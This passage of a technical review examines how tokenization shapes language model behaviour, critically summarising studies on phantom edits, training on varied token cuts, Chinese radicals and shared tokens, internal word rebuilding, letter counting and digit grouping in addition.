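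Unusual cuts also made all three models less accurate at matching sentences to their translations, a task that requires no writing. Ghosh and Jyothi used each model's final-layer vector for a sentence to find its translation among the FLORES sentences. Accuracy fell least for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and most for Thai. These models learn to write text, not to produce vectors for searching. A vector from an earlier layer might have been less affected, because Jain and colleagues saw the effect of the cut grow in the final layer during pretraining.

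### Phantom edits

All of these experiments change how the input is cut into tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues studied how models cut their output, using more than 11,000 word-replacement attempts. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in each article and told models from four families to replace only those. They classed an attempt as "replaced" if the model wrote a different word, "unchanged" if it wrote the same word with the same tokens, and "different" if it wrote the same word with other tokens. They call the last kind phantom edits. Among their examples, *HIV* came back as H·IV and *unbelievable* as un·bel·ievable.

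They infer from the changed tokens that the model "believes" it has made the replacement, because it compares the tokens and finds them different. They think the architecture is fundamentally unable to recognise that two token sequences can spell the same word.

They did not test the belief itself, for example by asking each model which words it had changed. The same result could also arise in at least two simpler ways.

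The brackets could put some ordinary failures to edit in the "different" group. In running text *February* follows a space, but in the marked article it follows a bracket, so most tokenizers give it different tokens in the two places. A model that ignores the instruction, copies the word and drops the brackets has to use the other token. For Gemma 3 4B, the model with the most detailed breakdown, 72% of phantom edits swapped one token for one other token, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute most of these to spaces.

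Some of the splits may have the same cause. A vocabulary often has a single token for a word with a leading space but none for the word without it, so un·bel·ievable may be the canonical split after a bracket.

The other explanation is that models sometimes cut words in unusual ways for no particular reason. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tested translation, spell-checking and rephrasing, none of which requires changing marked words. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and looked for identical answers with different token counts. When asked to translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German, Qwen2.5 7B produced the same text once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it had cut *südöstlichen* and *Brasilien* differently. The 28-token version would cost a customer 7.7% more.

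This happened regularly with the two open models and occasionally with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It was more common in languages with less training text. When one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models worked in Turkish or Swahili, at least 7% of the prompts led to identical answers at different prices. Chatzi and colleagues found that, in longer texts, a model that had once split a word into tokens in an unusual way usually split it the same way later. Belief in a replacement can't be the cause, because no replacement was involved.

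Decoding a model's answers and tokenizing them again sometimes produces different tokens, and how often depends on the model. Dong and Qin (2026) tested this in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* with four models answering arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Up to 5.2% of a model's answers came back with different tokens, though the differences never covered more than 0.08% of all tokens. The highest rates came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the others stayed below 0.4% of answers. In most cases the model had written several tokens where the tokenizer would use one.

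Random slips at that rate are much too rare to explain all the phantom edits, so the brackets or the instruction to replace a word must also contribute. The instruction could do so without any false belief, because it makes the original token less likely, and another way of spelling the same word in tokens may then be the next most likely output. To separate these explanations, one could ask the models to copy the marked articles without replacing anything and count the words that change tokens.

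Zheng and colleagues' two small tests also bear on the claim. Llama 3.1 could repeat words given in unusual cuts more than 90% of the time, so it can connect two token sequences that spell the same word. But it could hardly distinguish an unusual cut from a misspelling, which suggests that it represents exact spelling imprecisely. A weaker form of the claim, that a model might treat a new cut as slightly different text, therefore remains plausible.

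Ayoobi and colleagues also tried to prevent phantom edits by blocking the models from writing the tokens that had appeared in those edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models had been able to replace the words all along and that the tokenizer had been suppressing this ability.

Phantom edits were almost certain to fall, because the researchers blocked the tokens that defined them. The extra replacements have a similar explanation. A model that is blocked from writing *February* in its usual form must write something else, and since it was told to replace the word, it is likely to choose a substitute. The same would happen if the model had merely been copying the word. A fair control would block the tokens of words that the models had left unchanged and check whether replacements rise by as much.

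Chatzi and colleagues propose a more general remedy. At each step, they let the model choose only tokens that keep the whole output canonical, so the same text always has the same tokens and the same price. Answer quality and speed were about the same as with normal generation. In an example in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), the canonical encoding is already the most likely of a text's many encodings, which helps explain why the restriction does so little harm.

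It is still unknown whether phantom edits are a training artefact, because no one has varied a model's training to see if they go away. Many of them arise from duplicate tokens in the vocabulary, which a design like TokenMonster's avoids.

### Training on more than one cut

If a model struggles with unfamiliar cuts, training it on varied cuts should help. In 2020 Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced BPE-dropout, a training method that varies how words are cut without changing the vocabulary. The same word might appear as *sing* on one occasion and as s·ing or s·i·ng on another. They reported better results, as Kudo had in 2018 with a related way of sampling cuts. More recently, DeepSeek split some punctuation tokens at random while training its V3 model, but Zheng and colleagues note that the company published no test of whether this helped.

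Steger and colleagues tested how well the idea protects a model against unusual cuts. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, meaning they trained the finished model further, on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. They trained one version only on canonical cuts. They trained others on cuts from StochasTok, a method that repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, or from methods that choose more evenly among possible cuts. StochasTok can't produce every cut. In the toy vocabulary for *revolution*, the word can't be split into two valid tokens, so StochasTok could never produce re·v·ol·ution.

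The last column gives the change in accuracy when the test questions have random cuts, with every possible cut equally likely.

| Cuts in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical test (%) | Change with random cuts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, few splits | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok, many splits | 95.0 | −0.3 |
| Even choice among cuts with many splits | 94.8 | +2.8 |
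| Even choice among all cuts | 92.8 | +6.0 |

A loss of almost 30 points disappeared with the same tokenizer and vocabulary, and normal accuracy fell little or not at all. The loss therefore came from how the model was trained. The gains in the last rows are plausible because those questions are about letters, and finer cuts show more of the individual letters.

The result comes from a small model and a task that suits the method. Two other approaches by Steger and colleagues worked less well. A 50-million-parameter model that saw varied cuts in pretraining but only canonical ones in fine-tuning gained only mild protection. Showing an 8-billion-parameter Llama ten worked examples in unusual cuts, without extra training, reduced the loss on the letter questions from 11.5 points to 5.7. On six general benchmarks, the loss without the examples was only 1 to 5 points, and the examples reduced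 it slightly on most of them.

Unusual cuts can also enter training by accident. In reinforcement learning, some systems store the model's answers as text and tokenize them again before training on them, so the model can end up learning from tokens it did not generate. Dong and Qin imitated this by splitting tokens in two. For a small model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 altered the update to the model's weights 0.56 times as much as using a completely different batch of answers would have.

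The effect on the finished model was much harder to detect. In 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics, one run in each pair had a tenth of its tokens split. The model that trained on its original tokens finished ahead 14 times. Its average lead was 1.6 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 3.8. Real systems change at most 0.08% of tokens, over a hundred times fewer than in this test, so any harm from tokenizing text again is probably tiny, and keeping the original tokens avoids it altogether.

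The fix that worked for letter questions helped much less across languages. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it on the same benchmark in all the languages they studied. They trained some versions on many copies of each question in the canonical cut, and others on copies cut in a wide range of ways.

| Fine-tuning | Canonical test (%) | Random cuts (%) | Relative drop (%) |
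|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 8.5 |
| 30 copies, all canonical | 81.2 | 73.7 | 9.4 |
| 30 copies, varied cuts | 81.8 | 74.8 | 8.6 |

The paper describes this as an effective way to reduce sensitivity to how text is tokenized. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, even in languages the model had not practised, but most of that gain also appeared when all the copies used the canonical tokenization. Varying the tokenization added about one more point, and the relative drop in accuracy was unchanged in the end.

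The training may have been too light. Steger and colleagues used about ten times as many examples and a task with a much larger drop in performance. Ghosh and Jyothi's questions were in English, where Qwen was already most robust, so the model had little to correct and could not learn how Hungarian or Arabic words can be split. In those languages, the drop shrinks from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, which is the best evidence so far that at least some of it is a training artefact. Fine-tuning on varied cuts of Hungarian text would be a much stronger test and would take fairly little compute.

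## Word meaning: behavioural tests and the inside of the model

The rest of a sentence usually makes up for one badly understood word, so a model can keep most of its exam score when text is split into unfamiliar tokens and still treat some words as closer in meaning than they are. Researchers who study meaning therefore test single words, or even single characters.

In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021), Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze found that BERT, an early Google model, interpreted complex words better when they were split between meaningful parts. The title refers to a word that combines *super* and *bizarre* but begins with the letters of *superb*. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, points out that most of the gain came from keeping the root of a word whole. A root is often a common word with its own token, so the result is weak evidence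 about pieces that mean nothing.

### Chinese characters that begin with the same token

Haslett used Chinese to test such pieces. Chinese characters contain semantic radicals, components that often hint at a character's meaning. Tea (茶) and stem (茎), for example, both have the radical for grass (艹). The engineers who assigned computer codes to the characters in the early 1990s put characters with the same radical next to each other. The last of a character's three UTF-8 bytes has only 64 possible values, so neighbouring characters fall into blocks of 64 that share their first two bytes. Two characters with the same first two bytes have the same semantic radical about 84% of the time, compared with 2% for random pairs.

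BPE merges common pairs of bytes, so the first token of a rarer character is often its first two bytes. Characters that begin with the same GPT-4o token share a radical about 94% of the time. The exceptions occur because radicals don't change every 64 characters, as in this example:

| Character | Meaning | Radical | Bytes | GPT-4o tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 骆 | camel | horse | e9 aa 86 | 10151, 228 |
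| 骶 | tailbone | bone | e9 aa b6 | 10151, 114 |
| 驸 | extra horse | horse | e9 a9 b8 | 9722, 116 |

Characters with the horse radical continue past the point where the second byte changes from a9 to aa, and characters with the bone radical begin before it changes again. The character for "camel", which has the same radical as the one for "extra horse", therefore shares a token with the character for "tailbone" instead.

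Haslett paired each key character with four others of similar frequency, one that shared its first token, one that shared its radical, one that shared both and one that shared neither. Haslett then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether the characters in each pair had the same semantic radical. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a shared token or radical raised the probability of a "yes". Haslett controlled for similarity of meaning with fastText, an older program that gives each word a vector based on the contexts in which it occurs and does not use a Chinese character's bytes.

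| Model | Pairs per condition | Same first token | Same radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,286 | +22 | +57 |
| GPT-4o | 130 | +54 | +37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 204 | +43 | +19 |

All three models showed some knowledge of radicals. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered "yes" more often to pairs like the camel and the tailbone than to pairs like the camel and the extra horse. GPT-4 may look better only because its test characters were more common. The other two models have larger vocabularies with single tokens for most common characters, which left only rarer ones for their test.

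A question about radicals might encourage a model to rely on spelling, so Haslett also asked for ratings of similarity in meaning, from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals. For the OpenAI models, the score is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. When GPT-4 compared the character for camel with 驮, the load a pack animal carries, it gave a probability of 64.5% to a rating of 4 and 29.2% to a rating of 5, for a score of 4.22. The two characters share a radical but have different first tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, so the different tokens did not prevent a high rating.

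With radical and fastText similarity held constant, a shared first token still raised the rating across all pairs by 0.26 points in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama 3.1. A shared radical added 0.55 and 0.72. The first-token effect is the study's best evidence that tokenization affects meaning, though in GPT-4o it is small on a five-point scale.

In a third task, the models had to pick the odd one out of five characters, four of which shared a radical and a first token. If the fifth also began with that token, GPT-4o was 46 percentage points less likely to pick it and Llama 3.1 was 43 points less likely. If the fifth shared only the radical, the drops were 22 and 24 points, respectively. The GPT-4o result is based on only 75 groups of characters.

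### Characters that are a single token

A developer might try to avoid the problem by giving every character its own token. Haslett tested this by comparing characters that are one token with characters that are three tokens, one for each byte:

| Result | GPT-4, one token (%) | GPT-4, three tokens (%) | GPT-4o, one token (%) | GPT-4o, three tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when two characters share a radical | 21.9 | 98.6 | 43.2 | 99.9 |
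| Picks the character with a different radical as the odd one out | 40.9 | 98.7 | 58.9 | 99.8 |

The models did far worse on single-token characters, even though these are more common and presumably appeared more often in the training data. Haslett concludes that longer tokens hide useful information and that larger vocabularies will make the problem worse.

The table supports a narrower claim. Characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte, so a model can find the radical of a three-token character by comparing bytes, but it can't do this with a single-token character. This is mainly a spelling problem. A model can learn what 时 ("time") means by reading it in many sentences, without knowing that it contains the sun radical. In the odd-one-out task, a model may also group common characters by something other than their radicals, which is not a mistake. The three-token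 results for GPT-4o come from only 17 pairs and nine groups per condition.

### Suffixes in European languages

Haslett repeated the odd-one-out task with words in 12 European languages, using grammatical endings instead of radicals. In one French group, all five verbs have the ending *-ons*, which marks the "we" form. In GPT-4, the last token of *portons*, *sortons*, *perdons* and *nichons* is *ons*, but the last token of *entrons* is *rons*. In English, *whimpering* ends in the token *pering*, while *fermenting* and *professing* end in *ing*.

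| Fifth word | GPT-4 and GPT-4o pick it (%) | Llama 3.1 picks it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same suffix, same last token | about 20 | about 20 |
| Same suffix, different last token | 34 | 26 |
| Different suffix | over 90 | about 60 |

Random guessing would pick any given word 20% of the time. The model was therefore more likely to pick a word with an unusual last token, but a different suffix had a much larger effect. When all five words have the same suffix, the model has to pick one even though there is no right answer. A difference in tokens might only break a tie, in which case the test would exaggerate how much it matters how a word is split into tokens when the model has better evidence.

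The effect was significant in English for all three models, and Haslett infers that more training data won't remove it. Supporting that inference would require comparing models with more and less training, which the study doesn't do. In some other languages the effect was not significant, but the samples were sometimes tiny, with only 33 Finnish test items for GPT-4o.

### Words that share a token

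A shared token is often a reasonable sign of shared meaning. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, split tens of thousands of words in each of 41 languages with OpenAI's tokenizers. Words that shared a token were closer in meaning than chance or the length of the token would predict. GPT-4's tokens were uninformative in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but GPT-4o's were more informative.

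Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, tested whether shared tokens distort how models represent the similarity of words. They took word pairs in 17 languages and compared models' similarity scores with fastText's. Some pairs shared a token, such as the French *aspirine* and *morphine*, which share *ine*. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and fastText's was 0.22 for pairs without a shared token and 0.05 for pairs with one. For the internal vectors in the twelfth of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14.

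So the effect is visible inside a model as well as in its answers. But the internal measure probably overstates the effect, because it averages the vectors of all the tokens in each word. The vector for *ine* in *aspirine* will resemble the vector for *ine* in *morphine* even if the model has a good representation of each whole word elsewhere.

In the experiments that supplied the word pairs, people recognised a word faster after reading another that ended in the same token. Other shared endings of the same length helped less. Some of the inflated similarity may therefore resemble how people read.

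The researchers left out English because at most two of its 2,000 word pairs shared a token. Common English words are nearly always single tokens, so any harm from shared tokens rarely affects them.

### Invented words

A model can't have learned the meaning of an invented word, so it has to guess from the form. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five models two Italian tasks that 120 native speakers had already done. In the first, the speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The table shows how often each model agreed with individual people. Ranges cover two prompts, one of which told the model to answer as a young native speaker.

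| Model | Choosing an invented word (%) | Choosing a real word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2–53.8 | 56.4–59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2–54.3 | 55.5–58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5–52.8 | 55.5–58.3 |
| o4-mini | 54.2–56.1 | 57.8–58.5 |
| Minerva 7B | 54.8–58.8 | 44.3–50.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%. All the models except Minerva came close to fastText when the choices were real words, but all five fell well short when the choices were invented. The models were also inconsistent. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% of the items in the first task, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

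Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation. FastText builds a vector for an unknown word from all its overlapping strings of letters, while a language model receives the word split in only one way. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word *mesetta* into mes·etta, which isolates the Italian ending *-etta*, meaning "little". It splits *silargloipe* into sil·arg·lo·ipe, and none of these pieces gives a cue to meaning in Italian.

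They call this explanation speculative, and they did not test whether the models agreed with people more often on words like *mesetta*. They also suggest that most of the models saw relatively little Italian in training. Minerva, trained from scratch with Italian as a primary language, was the only model to do better than chance in the first task, and only with one of the prompts. FastText had an advantage because the original researchers had used it to choose which option counted as related. People agreed with each other only moderately, splitting about 70 to 30 on a typical item.

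### Real words and non-words

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested whether models can distinguish English words such as *sending* from non-words such as *monding*, a task psychologists call lexical decision. They trained small models on 10 million words, some with a subword tokenizer and some that read single characters, and also tested existing models. A model passes an item if it assigns lower surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is, to the real word than to the non-word. In one version of the test the word follows only a space, and in another it follows the beginning of a suitable sentence.

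| Model | Units | Common words, alone (%) | Rare words, alone (%) | Common words, in a sentence (%) | Rare words, in a sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 22 million parameters | characters | 99.0 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama, 30 million | subwords | 83.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2, 85 million | characters | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | subwords | 87.5 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 97.9 |

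Subword models did much worse on isolated words, but most of the gap disappeared when the words appeared in sentences. Larger subword models also did better, so part of the weakness is a training artefact.

The scoring method may account for some of the rest. Bunzeck and Zarrieß average the surprise over a word's tokens. Suppose *sending* is one token with a surprise of 14 bits, and *monding* is split into mond·ing, with 18 bits for the first token and 4 for the second. The non-word totals 22 bits, so the model gives it a probability 256 times lower. But its average is 11 bits per token, lower than the 14 bits for *sending*, so the model fails the item. The character models don't have this problem, because each non-word has as many letters as the real word it imitates. Averaging could explain why a subword version of GPT-2 scored 79.1% on rare words but only 35.6% on common ones, which are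 usually single tokens.

### How layers rebuild a word

The evidence from inside models points the other way. After attention, each layer of a transformer applies a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a layer at which the vector of a word's last piece comes to represent the whole word. They studied four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and reported the most detail for Llama 2 7B.

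For words that have their own token, the researchers split the word artificially, for example *cats* into ca·ts, and checked whether the vector for *ts* was closer to the vocabulary's vector for *cats* than to any other. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such vector to compare with, so they inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and checked whether it wrote the original.

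| Word | Whole word found at the best layer (%) | Found at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, cut artificially | over 80 | 93.2 |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40 | 66 |
| Word the tokenizer always splits | 64 | 77.4 |

The model had never received these vectors as inputs, so its repeating the word from one of them is good evidence that the vector represents a word. But for 22.6% of the words that the tokenizer splits, the model did not repeat the word from any layer's vector.

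Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps by which a model rebuilds a word that has been split into pieces. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, which it almost ignores in later layers. Feed-forward networks then add a vector for the whole word. When the researchers deleted these additions, about 5% of the layers' updates, the model rebuilt only 18% of a set of suffixed words instead of 85%. On questions about countries' capitals, with the country names split in two, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while deleting random updates lowered it to 74%. So the model uses the rebuilt word to answer questions.

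They also used a short training run to turn rebuilt vectors into new vocabulary entries, adjusting only those entries. The model then needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens, and its accuracy at predicting the next token of English Wikipedia text fell from 52.2% to 51.9%.

Llama 2's tokenizer cuts *northeastern* into n·ort·he·astern. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to read from a token's vector which token it was and which tokens came before it. For most tokens this worked through many layers. At the last piece of a split word or a famous name, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as though the whole word had overwritten its pieces.

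The classifiers can only detect information stored in a simple form, so they may miss traces of the pieces. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the drop to list all the words a model has stored, but the list contained fewer than 2% of the split words in their text. They tested only English and two Llama models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds signs of the same rebuilding in a model's weights, without running the model on any text.

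Models can also rebuild words that a researcher has split into single letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, 2026) gave three models exam questions split this way. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary entries closest to any vector in a layer. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5 7B between 51% and 55%.

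Yang and colleagues tested whether the recovered words mattered by removing from each vector the part pointing towards the recovered word. Accuracy fell substantially when they began in the early layers and hardly at all when they began late. They also blocked attention between the letters of each word. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery. Blocking it from the early layers onwards also lowered accuracy, while blocking it only in later layers had a much smaller effect.

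The recovery score is a poor guide to how many points a model loses on the exams, however. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost only a few points, while Llama lost more than 30. Yang and colleagues think the loss depends on recovery in the early layers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words in those layers and lost fewer points.

### Why some cuts fail

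Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied why models can rebuild a word from its pieces for some cuts but not others. They cut single-token words in two and compared the vector of the last piece, near the end of the model, with that of the uncut word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, po·or scored 0.91 and err·or 0.48, although both end in *or*. The score predicts behaviour. The model's most likely next token matched the one for the uncut word 78% of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest scores, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

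Splitting a word where a linguist would does not always make it easier for the model to process. When *advanced* was split as ad·vanced, the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the unsplit word. When it was split as advance·d, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*.

Busigin and Pinter then copied parts of the calculation from a successful word into a failed one. Copying the second layer's attention output from po·or into err·or moved the final vector towards *poor*, and doing this for all such pairs closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as *folder* and *food* cut after *fo*, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward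 network combines it with the last one. Words cut into six pieces took until about the seventh layer to combine. All twelve models they tested worked this way, though those with an older method of marking a token's position needed 5 to 10 layers instead of 1 to 5.

### Frequent words and rare words

The two sets of findings are consistent if how well a model rebuilds a word depends on how often it has seen that word. If *king* appeared thousands of times in training as k·ing, the model can store a separate vector for the whole word, which the feed-forward network retrieves. The model has little stored for a word it has seen only twice, so it has to rely on what the pieces meant elsewhere.

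Much of the evidence fits this account. Haslett's strongest token effects came from the two models whose test characters were rarer. Models scored close to chance on invented Italian words, which have no stored vector, and Llama 2 failed to repeat nearly a quarter of the words its tokenizer splits. Haslett's suffix test is harder to explain, because it used the 50,000 most common words in each language. But a rebuilt vector is only similar to the original, and a small difference may be enough to change which of five fitting words a model chooses.

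No study has tested this account directly. Busigin and Pinter measured only words with their own token, so their method can't be used on the rare names and technical terms where failure is most likely. Haslett's tests of characters and suffixes used only the models' answers, and the study of 17 languages compared Llama 3.1's internal vectors without measuring how well the model had rebuilt each word. A researcher could combine these methods by measuring how well an open model rebuilds each word in pairs of words that share a token, then checking whether its similarity ratings are too high only where rebuilding fails.

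If the rebuilding account is right, the traces left by splitting a word into tokens are mostly a training artefact, since they should fade as a model is trained on more examples of the word. Haslett objects that rebuilding doesn't explain where a word's meaning comes from in the first place. Early in training, a model may derive a wrong meaning from the pieces and store it as part of the whole word. Every language also has many words that are rare in any amount of text, so some traces will probably remain in practice.

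All the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The behavioural tests of meaning used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The studies of rebuilding used open models from 2024 or earlier, and those described here have at most 9 billion parameters. The newest model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, did little better than guessing with the invented Italian words. Repeating Haslett's rating task on a current model with a public tokenizer would take only a few hundred prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the task would need a different writing system, because their vocabulary already has a single token for nearly every Chinese character.

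## Spelling, numbers and strings: tasks that need units smaller than a token

A model can learn what *strawberry* means from the sentences around it, but those sentences almost never mention that the word has three *r*s. The model's input doesn't show the letters inside a token, or the digits if 347 is a single token, so the model has to learn them from indirect evidence.

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares spelling to the common-sense facts that people leave out of their writing because readers already know them. Some text, such as word lists and spelling rules, does show how words are spelled, but it is a tiny part of a model's training data.

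### Where letter knowledge comes from

Models still learn some spelling. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small GPT-style model on about 13 billion tokens of English web text, and a classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifier reached 66.7% on their own model, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On their own model, accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

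To find the source of this knowledge, they altered the training text and trained the model again, once with BPE and once with every whole word as a token:

| Training text | BPE (%) | Whole words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each token replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The text in the last row has no spelling patterns, yet the model still learned something about spelling with BPE, though not with whole words, because BPE's merges reveal letters. If BPE merges *t* and *h* early, an adjacent *t* and *h* nearly always end up in the same token, so a token ending in *t* is rarely followed by one beginning with *h*. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns a little about their letters. In a further test with hand-written merge rules, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 50.1% when the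 researchers replaced the tokens with random ones of the same length, which removed the pattern.

English spelling provides another clue. Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer that cuts every word into three-letter pieces without any merges, such as ent·erp·ris·e. The classifier scored 80.3% on pieces inside a word and 50.1% on pieces at the start of one. The letters before a piece limit what it can contain. For example, a piece that follows one ending in *q* almost certainly begins with *u*. It is not clear why the second piece gives no similar clue about the first.

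The 61.2% for whole words can't come from splitting words into pieces. Words that share letters often share meaning or grammar, like *slip*, *slide* and *slope*, or adverbs ending in *-ly*. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points when the researchers stripped grammatical endings from the training text, and by about as much when they stopped the classifier from relying on shared pairs of letters. Some of the evidence about a word's letters therefore comes from tokenization itself, even though it removes those letters from the model's input. The experiments used only English and small models, and larger models may rely on other clues.

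### How late it appears

Cosma and colleagues studied when a model learns to use letters. They trained models on 19 tasks, such as removing every *r* from a sentence or reversing the order of its words. Twelve required knowing the letters. They built the sentences from random "words", each a single token, so they could choose the vocabulary size and token length.

The models learned the whole-word tasks fairly easily. On the letter tasks they scored close to zero for a long time and then improved suddenly. The researchers also tried adding a small module of about a million parameters that reads the letters of each token and passes them to the main model, which still reads and writes tokens. The table shows when the letter tasks began to succeed, with four letters per token:

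| Vocabulary | Parameters (millions) | Training steps, ordinary model | Training steps, with letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

According to Cosma and colleagues, the delay in an ordinary model grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the delay by about 1.4, and the factors in the table are 1.44 and 1.36.

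The sudden jump may partly come from the scoring, which gives a rewritten sentence no credit unless every character is right. Sato and Sasano's classifier, which scores one letter at a time, improved gradually from 61.4% to 66.7% during training.

On Wikipedia sentences tokenized with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the ordinary 10-million-parameter model never learned the letter tasks, while the version with the module did. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and the table shows that larger models learn these tasks sooner. Real models therefore do better than the imaginary ones that miscounted the letters of *banana* however long they trained.

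Changing the training data can also help, without a new vocabulary. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) identify tokenization as a key factor in letter-counting failures. An early version of *StochasTok* reports that splitting text into tokens in varied ways during pretraining lets a model learn details of spelling. Steger and colleagues' small Llama model also learned to answer questions about letters through fine-tuning, even with ordinary tokenization.

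### From knowing letters to counting them

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on English strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to answer with only a number. The models therefore had to work out the answer before writing their first token.

| Task | GPT-4o (%) | Average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Count the different letters | 65.5 | 48.0 |
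| Find the position of a letter's first occurrence | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| Find the position of its last occurrence | 63.1 | 32.4 |

The famous question about how many r's are in *strawberry* is a letter-counting question, the easiest kind. Uzan and Pinter found that the number of tokens in a word hardly correlated with accuracy in letter counting (−0.05 on average). The number of times the letter occurs had the strongest correlation (−0.31), with models doing worse when it occurs more often. When asked to find a letter's position, GPT-4o did worse the longer the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25.

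They take the weak correlation as a sign that tokenization has little to do with counting errors, but their test is too limited to show this. All seven models read subword tokens, so there is no comparison with a model that takes individual letters as input. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which makes counting harder, but their tokens tend to be shorter, which makes the spelling of each token easier to learn. These two effects could cancel out and weaken the correlation.

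Studies of models' internal vectors suggest that models often encode a word's letters but fail to use them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models represent letters quite well in their early layers but often don't carry that information into later ones when they count. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found instead that models rely on middle and higher layers to reconstruct a token's spelling. Both findings may be right, since counting a word's letters and spelling it out are different tasks.

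### Adding long numbers

Numbers add a problem of their own, because the value of a digit depends on its position. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups digits in threes from the left, while people who write large numbers with commas group them from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use this sum:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
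| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Answer | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

When the digits in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 are grouped in threes from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two corresponding tokens, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. When they are grouped from the left, the columns don't match, because the answer has eight digits and the numbers being added have seven. To write the last token of the answer, 36, the model needs the last tokens of the two numbers, 0 and 6, and also the 8 at the end of 208 and the 5 at the end of 945. If the first number were 2302080, the answer would be 5831536, which also has seven digits, and the groups would line up as 230·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 583·153·6.

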